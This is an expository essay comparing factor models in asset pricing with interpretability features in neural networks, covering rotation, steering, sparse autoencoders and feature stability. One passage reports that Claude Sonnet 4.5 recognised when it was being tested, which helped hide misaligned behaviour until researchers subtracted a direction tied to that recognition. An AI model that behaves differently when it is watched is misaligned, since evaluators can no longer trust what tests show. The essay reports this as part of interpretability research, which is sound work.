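A recipe like this settles what a name refers to, so two analysts who follow it with the same data get the same series. But it doesn't show that these axes are better than others, since replacing SMB and HML with SMB + HML and SMB − HML gives a model that prices every asset identically. Kelly, Pruitt and Su (2018), in *Characteristics Are Covariances*, quote Fama and French's admission that, without a theory to specify the factors, the choice of version is "somewhat arbitrary".

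A factor's construction can also change while its name stays the same. When Fama and French later added factors for profitability and investment, they built the size factor, SMB, from different portfolios. Dartmouth's *Description of Fama/French 5 Factors (2x3)* defines the new SMB as the average of three small-minus-big spreads, one for each characteristic sorted alongside size.

Most researchers download the factors from French's website instead of building them. Akey, Robertson and Simutin (2024), in *Noisy Factors*, compared archived copies of the files. Between the 2005 and 2006 copies, 98 percent of the HML returns for the same months changed, by an average of more than 2 percentage points a year. They then ran fixed code on archived versions of the underlying stock data and found that data revisions did not account for the changes for months after 1963, so they attribute those changes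 to method. Switching from the 2010 copy to the 2022 copy changed more than half of the annual estimates of mutual funds' alpha, the return that factor exposures do not explain, by over 1 percentage point. Newer copies did not consistently price assets better, so pricing tests give no reason to prefer one copy.

Soebhag, Van Vliet and Verwijmeren (2024), in *Non-standard errors in asset pricing*, found that taking the cut-offs from all three main US exchanges instead of the NYSE alone raised the average Sharpe ratio from 0.46 to 0.63. Walter, Weber and Weiss (2022), in *Non-standard errors in portfolio sorts*, varied 14 such decisions for 40 characteristics. These decisions usually caused more variation in the estimated premia than sampling error did, but almost all the characteristics had positive premia regardless. A characteristic therefore seems to fix the rough direction of a factor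 but not its exact axis. Robertson, Akey and Simutin (2025), in *Noisy Factors in Law*, call this kind of problem the "law of conservation of judgment": methods that look objective move judgement around without removing it.

### Instrumented principal components

Instead of specifying portfolios, Kelly and colleagues use characteristics to explain the loadings. Their method, instrumented principal component analysis (IPCA), assumes that

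rᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = zᵢ,ₜᵀ Γ fₜ₊₁ + eᵢ,ₜ₊₁

where zᵢ,ₜ lists L characteristics of company i in month t, fₜ₊₁ contains K hidden factors, and Γ is an L × K table that converts characteristics into loadings. A company's loadings change when its characteristics do, so a small stock that grows into a big one gets a big stock's loadings. Estimation alternates between two regressions. With Γ fixed, a regression across stocks gives the factor values for each month. With the factor values fixed, a regression on all stocks and months gives Γ.

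Kelly and colleagues applied this to more than 12,000 US stocks from 1962 to 2014, using 36 characteristics. With four factors, the model's expected returns explained 1.8 percent of the variation in individual stock returns, compared with 0.3 percent for the five Fama–French factors. When the model included all 36 characteristics, only eight were statistically significant, and the book-to-market ratio, on which HML is based, was not among them.

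The characteristics restrict the possible factor spaces but do not fix the axes, since any rotation of the factors fits equally well if Γ changes to match. Kelly and colleagues choose one version using conditions like those of ordinary principal components, and say these conditions have no economic content.

If an analyst instead used as many factors as characteristics and named each factor after one characteristic, the names would depend on how the analyst recorded the characteristics. In the four-asset example, one analyst might record "is a bank" and "is a miner", each as 1 or 0. Another might record a constant 1 for every company and a score of −1 for banks and 1 for miners. The two lists contain the same information, but the first gives a bank factor and a mining factor, while the second gives a market factor and a spread factor.

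### When characteristic factors span the SDF

Even a well-defined characteristic factor may contain risk that has nothing to do with expected returns. Kozak and Nagel (2023), in *When Do Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing Factors Span the Stochastic Discount Factor?*, work out when this happens. They assume that expected excess returns are linear in the characteristics, μ = Xφ, where X has one row per stock and one column per characteristic. Portfolios that weight stocks by their characteristics then span the SDF if and only if the covariance matrix of returns has the form

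Σ = XΨXᵀ + UΩUᵀ, with UᵀX = 0

Here Ψ and Ω are matrices of suitable size. The condition separates the sources of risk into two groups. In the first, the stocks' loadings are mixtures of the characteristics, and in the second they are perpendicular to every characteristic. A source of risk whose loadings only partly overlap with the characteristics violates the condition.

Suppose banks A and B have value scores of 1 and 0, and miners C and D have scores of 0 and −1. Each point of score adds 3 percent to expected return. The only common risk is an industry shock with a standard deviation of 10 percent, which raises both banks and lowers both miners by the same amount. Each stock also has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. A value portfolio that buys A and sells D earns 6 percent on average with a standard deviation of 24.5 percent, a Sharpe ratio of 0.245. Much of its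 risk comes from betting on banks against miners. Buying 0.6 of A and 0.4 of C while selling 0.4 of B and 0.6 of D offsets most of this bet and raises the ratio to 0.329, the highest possible.

An analyst could also reach the higher ratio by adding industry as a second characteristic. The better portfolio is the value portfolio minus 0.4 times a portfolio that buys both banks and sells both miners. Industry helps even though it does not improve the prediction of expected returns once the value score is known. Kozak and Nagel therefore argue that the condition is more likely to hold approximately when a model includes many characteristics.

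Kozak and Nagel's data, on 9,201 US stocks from 1972 to 2021, support this. The table gives average squared Sharpe ratios for models with a constant and one characteristic. For the out-of-sample figures, they estimated the portfolio weights on data from before 2005 and applied them to returns from 2005 onwards.

| Construction of the factors | In sample | Out of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the characteristics alone | 0.88 | 0.47 |
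| One round of hedging against unpriced risk | 1.36 | 0.61 |
| Weighting by the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix | 1.64 | 0.89 |

In sample, the gain approached zero when the model used all 34 characteristics. With only a few characteristics, two portfolios can equally be called "value" because both use only the value score, yet carry quite different risks.

Two stocks with the same characteristic can also have different exposures to a factor. Filipović and Schneider (2025), in *Fundamental properties of linear factor models*, show that characteristics serve as loadings if the factors are uncorrelated with the remaining returns and those returns earn no premium. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two uncorrelated stocks each have a characteristic of 1 but variances of 4 and 1, and the factor is their average return. Their loadings on it are 1.6 and 0.4.

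### Why pricing success does not identify a risk

Many economists also refer to the theory that investors demand extra return for bearing certain risks. If stocks with high average returns also rise and fall together, the common movement looks like such a risk. In 2011 the economist John Cochrane argued that psychological explanations of prices do not naturally account for common movement. For example, investors who extrapolate recent returns might misprice last year's winners, but that does not by itself explain why those winners would all move together next month.

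Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2018), in *Interpreting Factor Models*, reply that we should expect common movement under either explanation. They first point out that the existence of factors that price all assets has almost no economic content, because if portfolios with the same payoff have the same price, one can always construct a single portfolio whose return prices everything. The fact that needs explaining is that the factors that price stocks also account for much of their common movement.

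Their explanation is the absence of near-arbitrage, meaning trades with extremely high Sharpe ratios. If mⱼ is the expected excess return on principal component j and vⱼ its variance, the highest squared Sharpe ratio available is

m₁²/v₁ + m₂²/v₂ + …

A component with an expected return of 3 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent would have a Sharpe ratio of 3, and traders would quickly eliminate the opportunity. If its standard deviation were 20 percent, the ratio would be only 0.15, and the expected return could persist. Large differences in expected returns can therefore persist only in components with large variances. A few such components dominate the returns of typical portfolios, so the stochastic discount factor (SDF) is approximately a function of those few. The argument does not depend on why expected returns differ.

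Kozak and Nagel restate a model in which sentiment produces this pattern. Arbitrageurs, who care only about means and variances, hold Σ⁻¹μ/a, where a is their aversion to risk. Sentiment investors, a share θ of the market, hold the same amount plus an extra demand s that has nothing to do with risk or return. If there is one unit of each stock, supply equals demand when Σ⁻¹μ/a + θs = 1 for every stock, and therefore

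μ = aΣ(1 − θs)

where 1 stands for a list of ones. The sentiment demand changes expected returns by −aθΣs, so its effect depends on the covariance matrix. Suppose there are 100 banks, each with a loading of 1 on a bank factor with unit variance and a noise variance of 1. If sentiment investors want one extra unit of every bank, each entry of Σs is 101. If they want one more unit of half the banks and one less of the other half, the entries are only 1 and −1. Enthusiasm for banks in general thus lowers their expected returns 101 times as much as enthusiasm for particular banks does.

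This is because arbitrageurs can bet against the favoured half of the banks and hedge by holding the other half. A bet against all banks exposes them to the bank factor, so they make it only if the price is attractive enough. An analyst studying the returns then finds that loadings on the bank factor explain average returns, just as they would if rational investors disliked or valued that exposure. In this example, though, sentiment caused the difference in average returns. The same reasoning answers Cochrane's question, because if last year's winners did not move together, arbitrageurs would already have removed their high expected returns.

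Kozak and colleagues found that a few principal components explain average returns on portfolios built from known anomalies about as well as popular named factors do. The components use no accounting data, so the names seem to add little to pricing in this setting. Kelly and colleagues found that the result does not extend to individual stocks, where characteristics helped a great deal.

The weakest premise is that near-arbitrage is absent. Lopez-Lira and Roussanov's hedged portfolio suggests that large rewards outside the main components can last for decades. *What is Missing in Asset-Pricing Factor Models?* (2023) likewise concludes that popular models mainly omit compensation for unsystematic risk, the part of returns that common factors do not explain. Even if this limits how much common factors can price, their success in pricing returns still does not show that they reflect rational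 risk. Distinguishing the two explanations requires evidence about what investors believe and want, beyond data on returns and characteristics.

### Coordinates that the architecture favours

Researchers fully know the operations of a neural network, unlike the causes of market prices, and some of those operations single out particular axes. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, replacing negative values with zero, so it changes the activation (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating them back can give (0, 0) instead. The only changes of coordinates that do not alter ReLU's effect are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number, so the neurons form a special basis for this architecture.

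Other parts of a network have no such basis. In attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, a language model computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and uses their product qᵀk. For any invertible matrix Λ, replacing every query with Λq and every key with (Λᵀ)⁻¹k leaves all the products unchanged. This is the same freedom as in a factor model, where loadings and factors matter only through their product. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the angle between two query directions is not a property of the function the network computes, because another set of weights computes the same function with a different angle. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to the tokens' positions, which reduces the freedom, but generally not enough to give the angles a fixed meaning.

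The freedom to change coordinates also depends on the place in the network. Changing the query and key coordinates does not affect the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Comparing angles in the residual stream may be legitimate even if comparing angles among queries is not.

This gives researchers a way to reject some claims about directions, but it is less useful for choosing units. A ReLU layer fixes its neurons except for their order and scale, yet individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. An axis can therefore have a special role in the computation without matching anything a person would recognise. The focus on function is also open to dispute, since someone who wants to know how one particular set of weights works may care about properties that a functionally equivalent set lacks.

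### Labelled concepts and the causal inner product

A researcher who wants recognisable units can start with human labels. One method takes the average activation for inputs that contain a concept and subtracts the average for inputs that lack it. The result depends on the choice of examples. Suppose French and legal text have perpendicular directions of unit length, and 80 percent of the French examples are legal but only 20 percent of the others are. The difference between the averages is then one unit of French plus 0.6 units of legal, which is 31 degrees away from the French direction. Even though every example is labelled correctly, the axis has a legal component, much as the value portfolio contained a bet on banks.

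Labels also don't specify whether the direction is a displacement, which is added to an activation, or a probe, which is used to read a value from one. Yao and colleagues stress that the two transform differently. If a change of coordinates multiplies activations by A, it also multiplies displacements by A, but it multiplies probe weights by (Aᵀ)⁻¹. For example, if a displacement and a probe are both (1, 1), a change of units that doubles the first coordinate turns the displacement into (2, 1) and the probe into (0.5, 1). Researchers who use a probe's weights as a steering vector therefore rely, explicitly or not, on an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

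Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch tried to base that rule on the model's outputs. A language model gives each context x a vector λ(x) and each possible next token y a vector γ(y), and assigns the token a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). As in attention, only the product matters, so ordinary angles between token vectors are arbitrary. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarises their proposal, the causal inner product. It makes concepts perpendicular if they are causally separable, meaning that they can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. Their concrete version is

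⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. If a change of coordinates multiplies every token vector by A, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, the two changes cancel, and the inner product stays the same.

Suppose the token vectors have variances of 4 and 1 along two uncorrelated coordinates. Changing a word's language moves its vector along (2, 1), and changing its gender moves it along (2, −1). The ordinary cosine between these directions is 0.6, but their causal inner product, which divides each coordinate's term by its variance, is 2 × 2/4 − 1 × 1/1 = 0. Multiplying the language direction by the inverse covariance also gives a steering vector, Cov(γ)⁻¹(2, 1) = (0.5, 1). Adding this vector to the context vector changes the relative score by 2 for two words that differ in language and by 0 for two words that differ in gender. Adding (2, 1) instead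 would change these scores by 5 and 3. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "causal selectivity" for the property of leaving other concepts' probabilities unchanged.

The geometry is less arbitrary than the original coordinates, but it still depends on a choice of token weights. The covariance gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however rare, and weighting tokens by frequency would generally give different angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the inner product to study separability across languages. It treats values near zero as a sign of separability and structured departures from zero as leftover association. This risks circularity, because if every departure counts as a fact about the concepts, no result can show that the geometry is wrong. A convincing test would need an independent judgement of which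 concepts are separable.

Even the right geometry would not determine the axes. After a change of coordinates that makes the covariance the identity matrix, any orthogonal rotation preserves every causal inner product. A factor model has the same freedom when its factors are required only to be uncorrelated and have unit variance. The individual directions still have to come from the concept labels.

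### Steering as evidence

The most direct test of a feature is to change it and observe the output. When Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the model's behaviour changed in ways that matched the features' descriptions, including for features related to deception, flattery and bias. This was important evidence that the features were more than summaries of the input. But the researchers acknowledged having no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations, and warned that knowing about lies is different from lying.

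Steering is weak evidence about axes because many directions have the same effect. Suppose later layers use only the French coordinate of an activation to determine whether the output continues in French. Adding (2, 0) raises that coordinate by 2, and so does adding (2, 2), which points halfway between French and legal. An experimenter who looked only at the language of the output could not distinguish them. In a layer with 768 dimensions, nearly every direction has some effect on a given probe's output, although a random direction typically has to be about 28 times as long as the probe's own to have the same effect. Choosing the direction with the largest effect per unit of length still requires choosing a geometry, because length depends on the inner product.

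Removing a direction is a stricter test in one respect, because it checks whether the network depends on something already present, but it has the same weakness. If an activation contains one unit of French, removing the direction halfway between French and legal cuts the French coordinate to 0.5. The model may then stop writing French even though it never used the mixed direction as a unit.

Yao and colleagues examine a well-known 2024 study in which Andy Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" in language models from the difference between average activations. Adding the vector and removing its direction both changed whether models refused requests. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions worked, but argue that the two results do not automatically support the same claim about a single direction. The vector's length affects the result of adding it but not the result of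 removing its direction, which depends only on the line along which the vector points.

Requiring an intervention to leave other concepts unchanged narrows the candidate directions. If later layers read concepts linearly, each concept that must stay unchanged rules out one dimension. But in a layer with 768 dimensions, a researcher who wants a given change in French and no change in 100 other concepts still has 667 dimensions of freedom. The remaining candidates also depend on which 100 concepts the researcher chooses. To show that the network uses a direction as a unit, researchers would need evidence that, without intervention, the feature varies with the behaviour and later layers read that direction rather than one that merely overlaps with it.

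## The view that a set of units is a tool chosen for a purpose

A fund manager who wants to cut a portfolio's risk doesn't have to settle whether the market really contains a bank factor. On the pragmatic view, researchers are often in the same position, and they should judge a set of factors or features by what it helps them do. They may need different sets for different jobs. The choice of axes can then matter a great deal, but only because some axes suit a job better than others.

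### Different factors for different jobs

Many risk managers already choose factors to suit a purpose. *Factors on Demand* (Meucci, 2024) uses one factor model to estimate risk and another to explain where a portfolio's results come from. It also selects the few most useful hedging factors from a longer list, depending on the investor.

One investor owns bank A from the four-asset example and can trade only an index that tracks the market factor. Selling 0.707 units of the index for each unit of A removes half of the variance in A that comes from the common factors. A second investor, who also owns A but can trade an index of banks, can remove all of it. The market factor is the useful unit for the first investor and the bank factor for the second, although both face the same returns.

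SimCorp (2024), which sells risk software, recommends using a statistical factor model alongside a "fundamental" one. The statistical model picks up short-lived risks quickly, but its factors change over time and are harder to interpret, so the fundamental model is better for explaining performance.

### Sparse autoencoders judged by tasks

The best-known statement of the pragmatic view for neural networks is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It came to see this measure as a mistake, because nobody knew what a lower but non-zero error implied about what an SAE could do.

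The team learned more from proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a larger goal. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs did help researchers discover things they had not known to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The team concluded that SAEs are good for open-ended discovery, but that a researcher who already knows which concept to study should usually collect examples of it instead.

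*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the approach with a case from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAE features did no better at this than a simpler steering direction.

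Correct units may still exist. The DeepMind team says that more ambitious work might succeed with time, and that some researchers should pursue it. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reached a similarly pragmatic conclusion by comparing training runs, as did Patrick Leask and colleagues by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. One critic replied to the DeepMind team that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so a field that demands early results may miss its most important discoveries.

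### A sparse autoencoder trained on returns

*Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns* (Han and Qu, 2026) trained an SAE directly on asset returns, so its features were also candidate factors. The main data were daily returns on 433 cryptocurrencies from 2019 to 2024, and a second test used 200 large US stocks from 2015 to 2024.

Each input was one day's returns, converted into ranks and then into scores with a roughly normal distribution. The SAE had a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and either 64 or 128 features in the main experiments. It therefore had fewer features than assets, unlike a typical SAE for a language model.

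To turn the SAE into a trading strategy, Han and Qu each day ranked the coins by their reconstructed scores. They bought the lowest fifth and sold the highest fifth, betting that the day's moves would partly reverse. They did the same with reconstructions from an equal number of principal components. They also used a "naive" contrarian strategy, in which they ranked the coins by their actual returns.

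The strictest test used only the first 748 days to choose the SAE's settings, then measured performance in five later periods of 248 days. The SAE portfolio was 20 to 26 percent less volatile than the principal-component portfolio in all five. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.33 higher on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

An exploratory analysis with 64 features shows where the advantage is. The figures are in rank-score units, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

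| Strategy | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive contrarian | 47.9 | 7.7 | 6.20 |
| SAE | 13.9 | 4.2 | 3.28 |
| Principal components | 18.1 | 6.8 | 2.67 |
| Same autoencoder without the L1 penalty | 16.3 | 6.4 | 2.53 |

The SAE beat principal components by lowering risk, not by raising returns, and the naive strategy beat both. It also did best with actual returns instead of scores, with an average Sharpe ratio of 4.74, against 2.26 for the SAE and 1.19 for principal components. These figures ignore trading costs and assume investors can trade at the same closing prices they use to rank the coins, which is impossible in practice.

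The volatility was lower mainly because the coins in each SAE basket moved together less. The average correlation between coins the SAE strategy bought was 0.008, compared with 0.039 for principal components. In a basket of 87 equally weighted coins with equal variances, that difference would cut volatility by 38 percent. The coins in the SAE baskets were slightly more volatile individually, so the reduction did not come from picking calmer coins.

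A standard method could produce most of the same benefit. Han and Qu kept the naive strategy's choice of coins but weighted them to minimise estimated variance. This closed about 73 percent of the volatility gap between the naive strategy and the SAE. On US stocks, the SAE was again less volatile than principal components in all five test periods, by 10 to 19 percent, but the reweighted naive strategy was even less volatile. By the pragmatic view's standard, the SAE is a useful improvement on principal components but not clearly the best tool.

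### Similar portfolios from different dictionaries

Han and Qu also trained the 64-feature SAE with five seeds in each test period. They matched the features of every two runs one to one to maximize total similarity. The matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.13. Random dictionaries of the same size averaged 0.117, because some random directions happen to lie fairly close together. The best match among all 3,200 pairs was only 0.23.

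Each run therefore learned an essentially different dictionary, yet the volatility reduction appeared with every seed in every period. Any of the runs would suit someone who only wanted a less volatile portfolio, but someone who wanted to know which forces move cryptocurrency prices would get a new answer each time. Han and Qu compared only individual directions, and they note that a larger space spanned by the features might still be stable.

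The instability may be due more to this experiment than to SAEs in general. The experiment used fewer than 2,000 days of data, and in the main 64-feature run the error was still falling when training stopped. On test data, the mean squared error was about 1.04 for most penalty settings. Predicting the average score for every coin would have done slightly better, since the scores have a variance of just under 1. By contrast, the similarity between runs of Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia was 0.813. A comparison with portfolios built from random directions would help show how much the learned features contribute to lower risk.

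An analyst could not have detected the problem from the features' labels, which sounded plausible. Han and Qu asked a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to label each feature based on the assets with the largest loadings. Its average confidence was 0.82 for the SAE's features and 0.81 for random directions. In both cases, nearly all the labels concerned momentum, volatility or liquidity. Random directions therefore serve an analyst who wants a convincing story about as well as learned ones do, so a pragmatic test needs a task that a bad decomposition can fail.

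### Language-model features and financial news

A second use of SAEs in finance starts from text. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) used a ready-made SAE with 131,072 features for Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. In the 2026 version of the study, they defined 46 economic topics, such as monetary policy and risk aversion, and had another model write example phrases for each. They then kept the 7,278 features that responded most strongly and specifically to one topic.

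They fed the model about 2.1 million overnight news alerts on US companies from 2015 to 2024. A regression on the features predicted whether each company's shares would rise, and a portfolio bought the 20% of shares with the best forecasts and sold the 20% with the worst. With equal weights, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 5.22, compared with 3.67 when the same procedure used the model's ordinary final-layer activations. Using only 50 SAE features gave 3.84. This is good evidence that the features contain useful information, but the SAE takes its input from an earlier layer than the benchmark does, so some of the gain may come from the choice of layer rather than from sparsity.

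The forecasts don't seem to depend on the identity of any single feature. The regression pools thousands of features, and a different dictionary could divide the same information differently without changing the predictions much. The 2025 version supports this. It selected 5,000 features by predictive power instead of topic, used a larger set of news articles, and also beat the final-layer benchmark, with a Sharpe ratio of 5.51 against 4.91.

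Explanations by topic may depend less on the choice of SAE than explanations by single feature. To find out which topics influence a forecast, Chen and colleagues add up the contributions of all the features in each topic. If another SAE had two interest-rate features in place of one, the total for the topic could stay about the same. Researchers could also use the same procedure to assign the new SAE's features to topics, then compare topics even where single features had no counterpart.

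Their steering experiments, however, rely on single features. Reducing one labelled as positive sentiment lowered the share of alerts that the model classified as good news from 67.6 to 58.4 percent. Reducing the feature also raised the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on these classifications, from 4.24 without steering to as much as 4.51. In another experiment, increasing a feature linked to quantitative easing (a central bank's large-scale purchase of bonds) removed the model's mistaken forecast that interest rates on short-term government debt would jump in the 2008 crisis.

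These results show that the chosen features are useful controls in this SAE. Every experiment used the same SAE, so the results don't show that another SAE would contain equivalent features. This hardly matters for steering alone, because a researcher can save and reuse a direction that works. It matters more for the claim that the model made its mistake because it overlooked quantitative easing, since that claim depends on the feature's name being right.

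An SAE can also help explain forecasts made without it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Price Charts Rhyme*, predict stock returns by using a vision model's ordinary activations to find similar price charts from the past. They add an SAE afterwards to interpret what makes charts similar in the model's representation. Moving the current chart's representation away from a "high-volatility range" feature lowered the strategy's Sharpe ratio from 6.37 to 2.32, so that direction clearly affects the forecasts. The feature names are less certain, since feature 16299 appears both as "sustained uptrend" and as "discrete winner", a term for a stock whose gains came in a few large jumps.

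### When the same unit has to recur

Whether unstable units are a problem depends on what must stay the same for a use to succeed.

| Use | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Forecasting a portfolio's risk | The estimated covariance matrix |
| Choosing assets to trade | The forecasts, or at least the results of trading on them |
| Steering a model | The effect of one saved direction |
| Attributing returns to a named factor | The factor, from one period and one analyst to the next |
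| Showing that a model lacks a concept | Whether the concept, if present, gets a feature in every run |

The documentation of skfolio, a software library for building portfolios, lists both risk forecasting and performance attribution among the uses of factor models. Rotation does not change the risk forecast, but it can make attribution meaningless. Suppose an analyst re-estimates the four-asset model every year and gets the bank and mining factors one year and the market and spread factors the next. On one day in each year, bank A gains 2 because banks rise and miners do not move. The analyst attributes the whole gain to factor 1 in the first year's report, but splits it equally between factors 1 and 2 in the second year's. A reader would conclude that the source of the gains had changed, even though the market had not.

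A pragmatist can fix this by choosing the attribution factors in advance and keeping them, as in the Fama–French recipes. Stability then comes from a convention, and the analyst can still use whatever model forecasts risk best. An SAE user can likewise save one dictionary and apply it to all future inputs, but only while the dictionary remains suitable. Han and Qu retrained their SAE for each test period, so a feature from one period generally would have no counterpart in the next. Even if a dictionary is saved, other researchers have no reason to prefer it to the one they would get from a different seed.

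Auditing a model is harder still. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Tatsat and Shater (2025) of Barclays, proposes using SAE features to detect bias and to help satisfy regulators. An auditor who finds a feature that seems to represent a customer's ethnicity, for instance, can check whether changing it affects lending decisions. That evidence can be enough to support the finding even if the feature never appears in another run. Failing to find such a feature is much weaker evidence, because the SAE might not have learned one for that concept in this run.

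Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model represents a certain concept, and that if it does, 3 in 10 training runs will produce a recognisable feature for it. One run without the feature lowers the probability only to 41 percent. Ten independent runs without the feature would lower it to about 3 percent. Repeated training can therefore partly make up for unstable features. For a concept that the auditor can name in advance, a probe trained on labelled examples may be a better test, as the DeepMind team's advice implies. An audit that relies on an SAE also has to control who chooses the seed, since a company that could pick among many dictionaries could submit one that lacks the unwelcome feature.

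## Whether repeated fits recover the same factors or features

Researchers trust a factor or feature more when it keeps turning up in repeated fits, and an auditor who trains ten SAEs to look for one concept relies on the same kind of repetition. But repeated fits test different things in the two fields. Running principal component analysis twice on the same returns gives the same components, because the calculation has no random element. If two years of returns give different components, the cause is therefore limited data or a changing market. SAEs trained on the same data can differ if their seeds do, which shows that training can settle on more than one dictionary.

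### Components from a short history

Bernstein, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models*, work out how far estimated components are from the true ones when there are many assets but few periods. The true components are the ones an analyst would find with no asset-specific noise and an unlimited history. Ordering the components by variance fixes the axes, so any rotation is an estimation error and not a free choice.

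They measure the error by the squared sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, which is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. As the number of assets grows and the number of periods n stays fixed, the error approaches

total error = OE + (1 − OE) × RE

The out-of-subspace error, OE, measures how far the estimate lies outside the true factor space. The rotation error, RE, measures how far the estimate's projection onto that space is rotated from the true direction. With OE = 0.2 and RE = 0.25, the total error is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. In angles, the estimate is 27 degrees outside the space, its projection is 30 degrees from the true direction, and the estimate itself is 39 degrees from the true direction.

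Asset-specific noise causes the first kind of error. The formula is

OE = δ²/(nλ + δ²)

where δ² is the average noise variance and λ is the suitably scaled variance of the component over the sample. Rotation error would remain even without noise, because it comes from having seen the factors themselves on only a few days. Take two factors with perpendicular loadings of equal length. In the long run they are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.2 and 0.8, but over 60 days they happen to have a covariance of 0.1, which is an unremarkable amount for such a short sample. If the sample variances are otherwise correct, the components turn by 13 degrees and RE is 0.05. With long-run variances of 1.05 and 0.95, the same chance covariance turns them by 32 degrees and RE is 0.28.

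An analyst can estimate OE from the returns. The small non-zero eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix come from noise alone, so their average shows how much noise contributes to each large one. If that average is 1 and a component's eigenvalue is 5, the component's OE is about 0.2.

No such estimate exists for RE. The true directions depend on how the factors move in the long run, but the returns only show how they moved on the days in the sample. Bernstein and colleagues prove that, with two or more factors, the same returns are compatible with every rotation error from 0 to 1, even if the analyst knows the factor values on each day. In the example, the analyst would know only that the total error was between 0.2 and 1. Adding more stocks doesn't help, because the sample still covers the same days.

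This result is less discouraging than it sounds because the proof assumes almost nothing about how factor returns arise. An analyst who assumes that daily factor returns are independent draws from one distribution can calculate how likely a large rotation is. Under suitable conditions, the rotation error also shrinks to zero as the return history gets longer. But the analyst must base the assumption on something other than the returns.

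The result also affects what counts as a repeated test. Two analysts who study different stocks over the same three months observe the same factor movements. If both use many stocks with similar patterns of loadings, their estimated factors will rise and fall almost identically, even if both sets of axes are rotated 30 degrees from the true ones. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the axes are correct. A third analyst using data from a different three months would provide a real check.

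Bernstein and colleagues simulated a US stock market 1,000 times to see how large the errors might be in practice. The market had three factors with annual volatilities of 16, 8 and 6 percent, and each stock had noise of 40 percent. The table gives their average errors for 3,000 stocks. The last two columns give rough estimates, calculated from those errors, of the cosine similarity between two fits on separate periods, assuming that the fits' errors are independent.

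| Factor | Error with 20 days | Error with 250 days | Similarity of two 20-day fits | Similarity of two 250-day fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30° | 8.5° | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Second | 56° | 19° | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Third | 66° | 24° | 0.17 | 0.83 |

A month of data gives a rough idea of the first factor but is almost useless for the third. With a year of data, two analysts would recognise each other's third factor but disagree about many of the details.

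Out-of-subspace error made up 80 to 93 percent of the total error for each of the three factors, so most of the error was the kind an analyst can estimate. That share depends on the volatilities chosen. The first factor has four times the variance of the second, which keeps the two from mixing, and factors with nearly equal variances would rotate much more. The simulated market's long-run covariances also stay fixed, while a real market's can change. When they do, a difference between two years may come from poor estimates, changes in the factors, or both.

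### Pairing up the features of two runs

Each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so researchers have to pair the features before they can compare runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the reading directions and once on the writing directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

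A simpler rule matches each feature to its nearest counterpart, even if several features share the same one. If one run has "French" and "Canadian French" while another has only "French", the simpler rule may count both features as matched, but a one-to-one rule leaves one unmatched. The difference seldom matters in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules and got nearly identical sets of matched features.

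The threshold matters more, because a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of just over 45 degrees between two directions. The test therefore cannot detect a 45-degree rotation of two perpendicular axes, which is the largest possible before each axis is closer to the other's original line than to its own. In the four-asset example, the market factor would count as a match for the bank factor, and the spread factor as a match for the mining factor. A similarity of 0.7 is still far above chance, since two random directions in a layer with 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04.

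Most matches seem to be much better than this worst case. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether features that matched by direction were also active on the same tokens. The median correlation between matched features' activation strengths was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-closest candidates.

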